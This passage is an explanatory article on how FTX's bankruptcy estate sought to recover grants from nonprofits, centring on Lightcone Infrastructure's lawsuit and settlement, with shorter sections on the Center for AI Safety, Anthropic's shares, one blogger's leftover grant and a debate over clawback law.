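The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received $6.5 million between May and September 2022, far more than ARC. It is best known for a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which the heads of several AI companies signed.

On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to help it get documents and information about the payments. According to the filing, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023), the Center had "rejected the Debtors' requests to voluntarily provide an accounting". The estate's lawyers said that a phone call in August and e-mails in early October had failed to resolve the matter, and that the Center had not replied to a formal request on 10 October. The Center had not answered PYMNTS's request for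 comment when the article appeared.

A bankrupt estate usually makes this kind of request before any lawsuit, to find out where its money went and decide whether a claim is worth bringing. A recipient may have sound reasons not to volunteer the answers, because disclosing what it received, spent and still holds would show the estate how much it could collect. So the Center's refusal is not evidence that it meant to keep the money. EV's lawyers were similarly cautious. They strongly advised EV against public statements, and for a time its staff needed approval for anything they said publicly about FTX.

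It is unclear how the dispute ended or whether the Center repaid anything, and its $6.5 million should not be counted among the repayments.

### Anthropic's shares

Anthropic, an AI company sometimes listed alongside these grantees, had no grant to return because FTX's $500 million had bought shares. The shares belonged to the estate after the bankruptcy, and by May 2024 it had sold about two thirds of them for $884 million, according to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). That was more than two and a half times the roughly $333 million FTX had paid for those shares, and over twelve times the examiner's total for all nonprofits. Creditors gained because FTX had received an asset that could be resold, which a research grant does not provide.

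### Money left over after the deadline

Elizabeth van Nostrand, a blogger, had about $6,600 left of her $33,000 FTX grant. She had spent the rest on her own salary and on researchers she was trying out. The estate never sued her. She received one e-mail supposedly from the estate, but it looked like a scam, so she ignored it. The deadline for a lawsuit passed in November 2024, and everyone she knew who had FTX money was keeping it.

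For a few months she kept hers too. Then she noticed that none of her reasons seemed very good when she imagined explaining them to a stranger. She eventually argued that a prosperous economy depends on people being able to trust one another with money, and that each theft damages that trust a little, however good the cause. The usual way to discourage theft is to make sure that thieves don't keep what they take. But FTX's leaders had stolen partly to pay for charitable projects, so she thought it was also important not to carry out those projects with the remaining money.

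This ruled out the compromise of starting a new project and counting the $6,600 as payment for it. The person who had awarded her grant had let her redirect the money to anything reasonable, so almost any project she chose would have given FTX something it wanted. She thought payment for work she had already finished was different, because people should get to keep what they have earned.

She e-mailed the estate for months to offer the money and got no reply. If her public post also went unanswered, she planned to give the money to Feeding America, a network of food banks, because FTX had shown no interest in poverty in the United States. The deadline had passed, so she no longer risked having to pay the estate the same sum as well. The donation would meet her aim of keeping the money from FTX's favoured causes, but not her aim of returning it to the customers FTX had robbed.

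A commenter agreed with van Nostrand's broad definition of spent money, but thought it should be much more generous for individuals than for charities. Someone who works for a year on a grant gives up the pay she could have earned elsewhere. A charity that spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research has only done what it exists to do. If it later repays the money, it ends up roughly where it would have been without the grant.

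This argument holds for a charity that would have done much the same research anyway and can find another $500,000. EV, GiveWell and CarbonPlan were close to that position because they had reserves or willing donors. The argument is much less convincing for a charity that expanded because of FTX's money and has no other donor to replace it, since repaying could force the charity to close programmes it had run before the grant.

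## Lightcone: a grantee that had spent the money

Lightcone Infrastructure expanded quickly in 2022 with FTX's money and encouragement, and it had spent or committed nearly all of its grants by the time the exchange failed. Lightcone is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs LessWrong, a forum whose users often discuss AI risk, and the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research. In 2022 it also ran shared offices for researchers and bought a hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, to turn into a conference centre.

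Lightcone was legally a project of its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its workshops on reasoning. The estate therefore wrote to CFAR about the grants. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, had incorporated a separate nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., but he said the most real thing it had ever done was hold $50 he had put in its bank account.

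### What FTX paid

The estate's complaint against Lightcone and CFAR covers $4.9 million, all from 2022. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) breaks this down into a $2 million grant in March and 14 later transfers worth $2.9 million. With the dates and purposes from the complaint, the payments were:

| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | $2 million | Grant |
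| 8 July and 20 September | About $400,000 together (what remains after the others) | Probably grants |
| 13 July | $500,000 | Hotel deposit |
| 18 August | $500,000 | Hotel deposit |
| 3 October | $1.5 million, in ten transfers | General support for Lightcone |

Without the deposit, the payments come to $3.9 million, close to Habryka's figure of around $4 million in grants. The two sides disagreed about the deposit and what Lightcone owed.

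Habryka said that nearly all the grant money went on work FTX had wanted to support, mainly the shared offices and the two forums. The $1.5 million October grant is the hardest to fit into this account, because it arrived only 39 days before the bankruptcy. Lightcone was spending roughly $8 million a year at its peak, or about $850,000 in 39 days, so it probably still held some of the October grant when FTX failed. But it may already have owed that money to others. Habryka later used the broader phrase "spent or committed in contracts", and Lightcone was renovating the hotel at the time.

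### The $1 million hotel deposit

Both sides agreed that FTX wired $1 million to a title company, which holds a buyer's money in escrow until a property sale is complete. The estate said the money was a loan that Lightcone or CFAR should have repaid once the hotel's financing was in place, and that FTX's records showed no repayment.

Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, and the title company was due to send the deposit back to FTX around then. FTX went bankrupt a week later. Everyone Habryka knew at FTX had left, and the title company apparently could not reach North Dimension, the FTX company whose account had paid the deposit. After a few weeks it asked Lightcone for help, and Lightcone passed on the contact details it had. In June 2024 Habryka guessed that the title company still held the money, and said he did not know why the estate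 hadn't collected it.

If he was right, the estate could have recovered this million by writing to the title company. But the delay is strange on either account. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that escrow in California usually takes four to eight weeks, and by June 2024 the money had been waiting for 19 months. The estate had been inviting repayments since December 2022. It may have included the deposit in its suit because section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code also allows recovery from whoever a payment was meant to benefit, even if they never received the money.

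The deposit was also part of a wider dispute over whether FTX had paid for the hotel. The estate, which had not yet seen Lightcone's books, alleged that a good part of the October grant had gone towards buying and renovating it. Habryka told a newspaper that no FTX funds had gone into the purchase. A Lightcone comment on the forum, in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, supports him on the price, saying that Lightcone bought the hotel with a loan of about $16.5 million from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and is a major donor to AI safety. FTX's deposit helped Lightcone secure the deal, even if none of it went towards the price.

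The hotel was Lightcone's one large asset, so the estate had a reason to stress the connection and Lightcone had a reason to deny it. But the hotel may not have been worth much to the estate. Including money for renovation, the debt on it grew to about $20 million, roughly what Habryka thought the building was worth.

### From unanswered letters to a settlement

Lightcone finished paying for the renovation in early 2023. By then it had run out of money, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter.

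The estate wrote to CFAR several times in 2023, and Habryka admitted that he left some of the letters unanswered. He wanted to choose a bankruptcy lawyer carefully, so he spent months interviewing candidates and asked each one how to respond. He recalled that all of them told him to wait, because they doubted that the estate was ready to settle such claims and thought it would use anything he told it against him. He later called not replying "kind of a mistake". He added that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, but that he did not feel very guilty about a high-stakes decision of a kind he had never faced before.

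In October 2023 the estate asked the bankruptcy court to let it examine CFAR's records, according to *FTX Seeks Records From Effective Altruism-Tied Org In Ch. 11* (Keely, 2023). Two days later it made a similar request about the Center for AI Safety. The estate said CFAR replied only after the filing about CFAR's records. Three weeks later CFAR asked the judge to throw out the estate's subpoena, according to *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena* (Lever, 2023).

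Before the lawsuit, Lightcone offered to settle for about $700,000, or 17.5 per cent of the grants. It apparently had some $900,000 in assets and cash at the time. Habryka said the offer was more than Lightcone had left unspent and uncommitted when FTX collapsed. The estate rejected it and made no counter-offer.

A forum commenter asked whether the offer would also have required the estate to give up its claims against CFAR and the company that owned the hotel. If so, he argued, Lightcone's own inability to pay gave the estate little reason to accept. Habryka said he could not answer without risking the confidentiality of his legal advice. The question matters because 17.5 per cent is a reasonable offer from an organisation with almost nothing else, but a low one from a group with other assets. By late 2024 Lightcone also owned outright a building next to the hotel, worth about $1 million,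 but was having trouble getting a bank to lend against it. Its ownership of the building doesn't show that it could have raised cash from it a year earlier.

On 13 May 2024 the estate sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. and the company that owned the hotel. PacerMonitor also lists the FTX Foundation as a defendant. The estate sued even though it already expected to repay customers in dollars, because any extra money would still go to creditors.

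In July Lightcone asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The same court later let similar claims against the Goodly Institute proceed, which suggests that Lightcone would have struggled to get the whole case dismissed. The two sides settled for $1.7 million before the end of 2024.

### What the settlement cost and who paid

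Habryka later put the cost at around half of the money FTX had given Lightcone, plus another 15 per cent in legal fees. The "half" refers to the $1.7 million settlement, which was about 43 per cent of the $4 million in grants. At 15 per cent of the grants, the legal fees were about $600,000, bringing the total to about $2.3 million, or 58 per cent of the grants. If the estate also recovered the hotel deposit from the title company, it got back $2.7 million of the $4.9 million it had sued for, or 55 per cent, before its own legal costs.

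Habryka thought "returning" was not quite the right word, because Lightcone had already spent FTX's money and had to find the $1.7 million elsewhere. In 2023 it asked its two biggest remaining funders for money to give to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes grants mainly on Tallinn's behalf, gave Lightcone money without specifying whether it was for this purpose. Habryka said the amount was barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

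Tallinn and the fund's parent organisation eventually provided the $1.7 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists a 2024 gift of $1,720,000 from Tallinn to Lightcone through CFAR. The page describes the gift only as general support, but the amount and year make it very likely that this was the settlement money.

Most of the money was an advance on future donations. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone in future, until the half he withheld added up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations. In effect, Tallinn and the fund's parent gave Lightcone about $410,000, and Lightcone would bear the other three quarters of the settlement by receiving smaller donations over several years.

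Lightcone was short of money at the time. FTX's grants had ended, and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, would no longer fund Lightcone. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank. Its staff had taken half pay on average for six to eight months, and Habryka had given up his own salary and donated about $300,000. The lawsuit also took up much of his time and delayed his plan for a new institute to study humanity's long-term future.

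### Whether Lightcone should have come forward sooner

After a newspaper reported on the lawsuit in June 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why Lightcone had not offered to return the money or settle much earlier. Habryka had often written about the harm the effective altruism movement had done through its ties to FTX, so the critic found it strange that he hadn't paid back money that might have come from fraud. Effective Ventures had repaid everything it received in 2022. The critic also pointed out that spending a grant on good causes does not remove the legal duty to repay it.

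Habryka did not dispute the legal point. He answered that there was not much left to return by the time the fraud became clear, and that he would probably have come forward if Lightcone had been able to pay. Lightcone was in a much harder position than ARC, which still had most of its grant and had acknowledged that the moral question was more complex for groups that did not. Repaying $4 million in early 2023 would almost certainly have forced Lightcone to close.

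His answer explains why Lightcone didn't pay, but not why it didn't write back. Lightcone could have told the estate it had no money, and its debts and accounts would have supported the claim. An early reply might not have led to a cheaper settlement, since the estate later rejected $700,000 without naming another figure. But months of silence gave the estate a reason to go to court for information, and Lightcone then had to pay lawyers to respond.

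Lightcone does not seem to have tried to hide the grants. In mid-2023 Habryka told potential donors that FTX's creditors might have a legal and moral claim on some of Lightcone's money. A reader warned that this could encourage people to sue. Habryka replied that he had discussed it with CFAR and others and had decided to be open, though he was prepared to refuse payment if anyone made a demand he considered extortionate.

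### The argument over clawback law and charities

Habryka thought that bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" in its treatment of nonprofits. He said the law had left several judges little choice but to rule against charities, and that those judges had then called for Congress to change it. One small change he favoured was to extend the 1998 protection for individuals' charitable gifts to gifts from companies and foundations.

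A commenter with detailed knowledge of bankruptcy law replied that this would not have protected Lightcone, because the exception for intentional fraud would still have applied, as it did to charities that had taken money from the fraudsters Bernard Madoff and Tom Petters. Congress would also have to decide how much a company could safely give away. If the law applied the 15 per cent limit for individuals to companies and counted sales as income, a grocery chain with $1 billion in sales and $20 million in profit could give away $150 million with little risk of a clawback. A limit based on profit would avoid this, but it would not have helped FTX's grantees, because FTX had reported large losses to the tax authorities.

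The commenter saw a similar problem with shortening the period that a clawback can reach, as one state had done for charities after a fraud there hurt many of them. FTX paid Lightcone over just seven months, so only a very short period would have helped. He argued that the owners of a failing company could use such a rule to give away whatever was left, since most people would rather see their money go to charity than to their creditors.

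His main objection was about fairness to the victims. When Lightcone spent FTX's money on its forums and offices, it got at least some of what it wanted for its mission, even if the work was not worth the full price. The customers who may have owned that money got nothing. He was therefore reluctant to support any reform that would prevent victims in a case like FTX's from recovering a meaningful amount.

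This is a good argument against letting charities keep everything, but it doesn't show that they should repay everything. The customers' loss is the same whether or not a charity has spent its grant, but repayment is much harder for a charity that has. Lightcone's settlement partly reflected this, though the reduction came from bargaining, not from any rule protecting charities that spend a grant in good faith. Lightcone also had to pay legal fees, which helped neither the customers nor its own work.

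The commenter suggested that large corporate gifts might get strong protection only if the donor had passed a thorough independent audit. Without one, he would rather warn charities about the risk than insure them at the creditors' expense. An audit requirement would give charities a clear test to apply before spending the money. It would work better for a $1.5 million grant than for a $30,000 one, since few companies would commission an audit to make a small gift. Habryka wanted to continue the discussion but said it might have to wait a year because the lawsuit was still under way.
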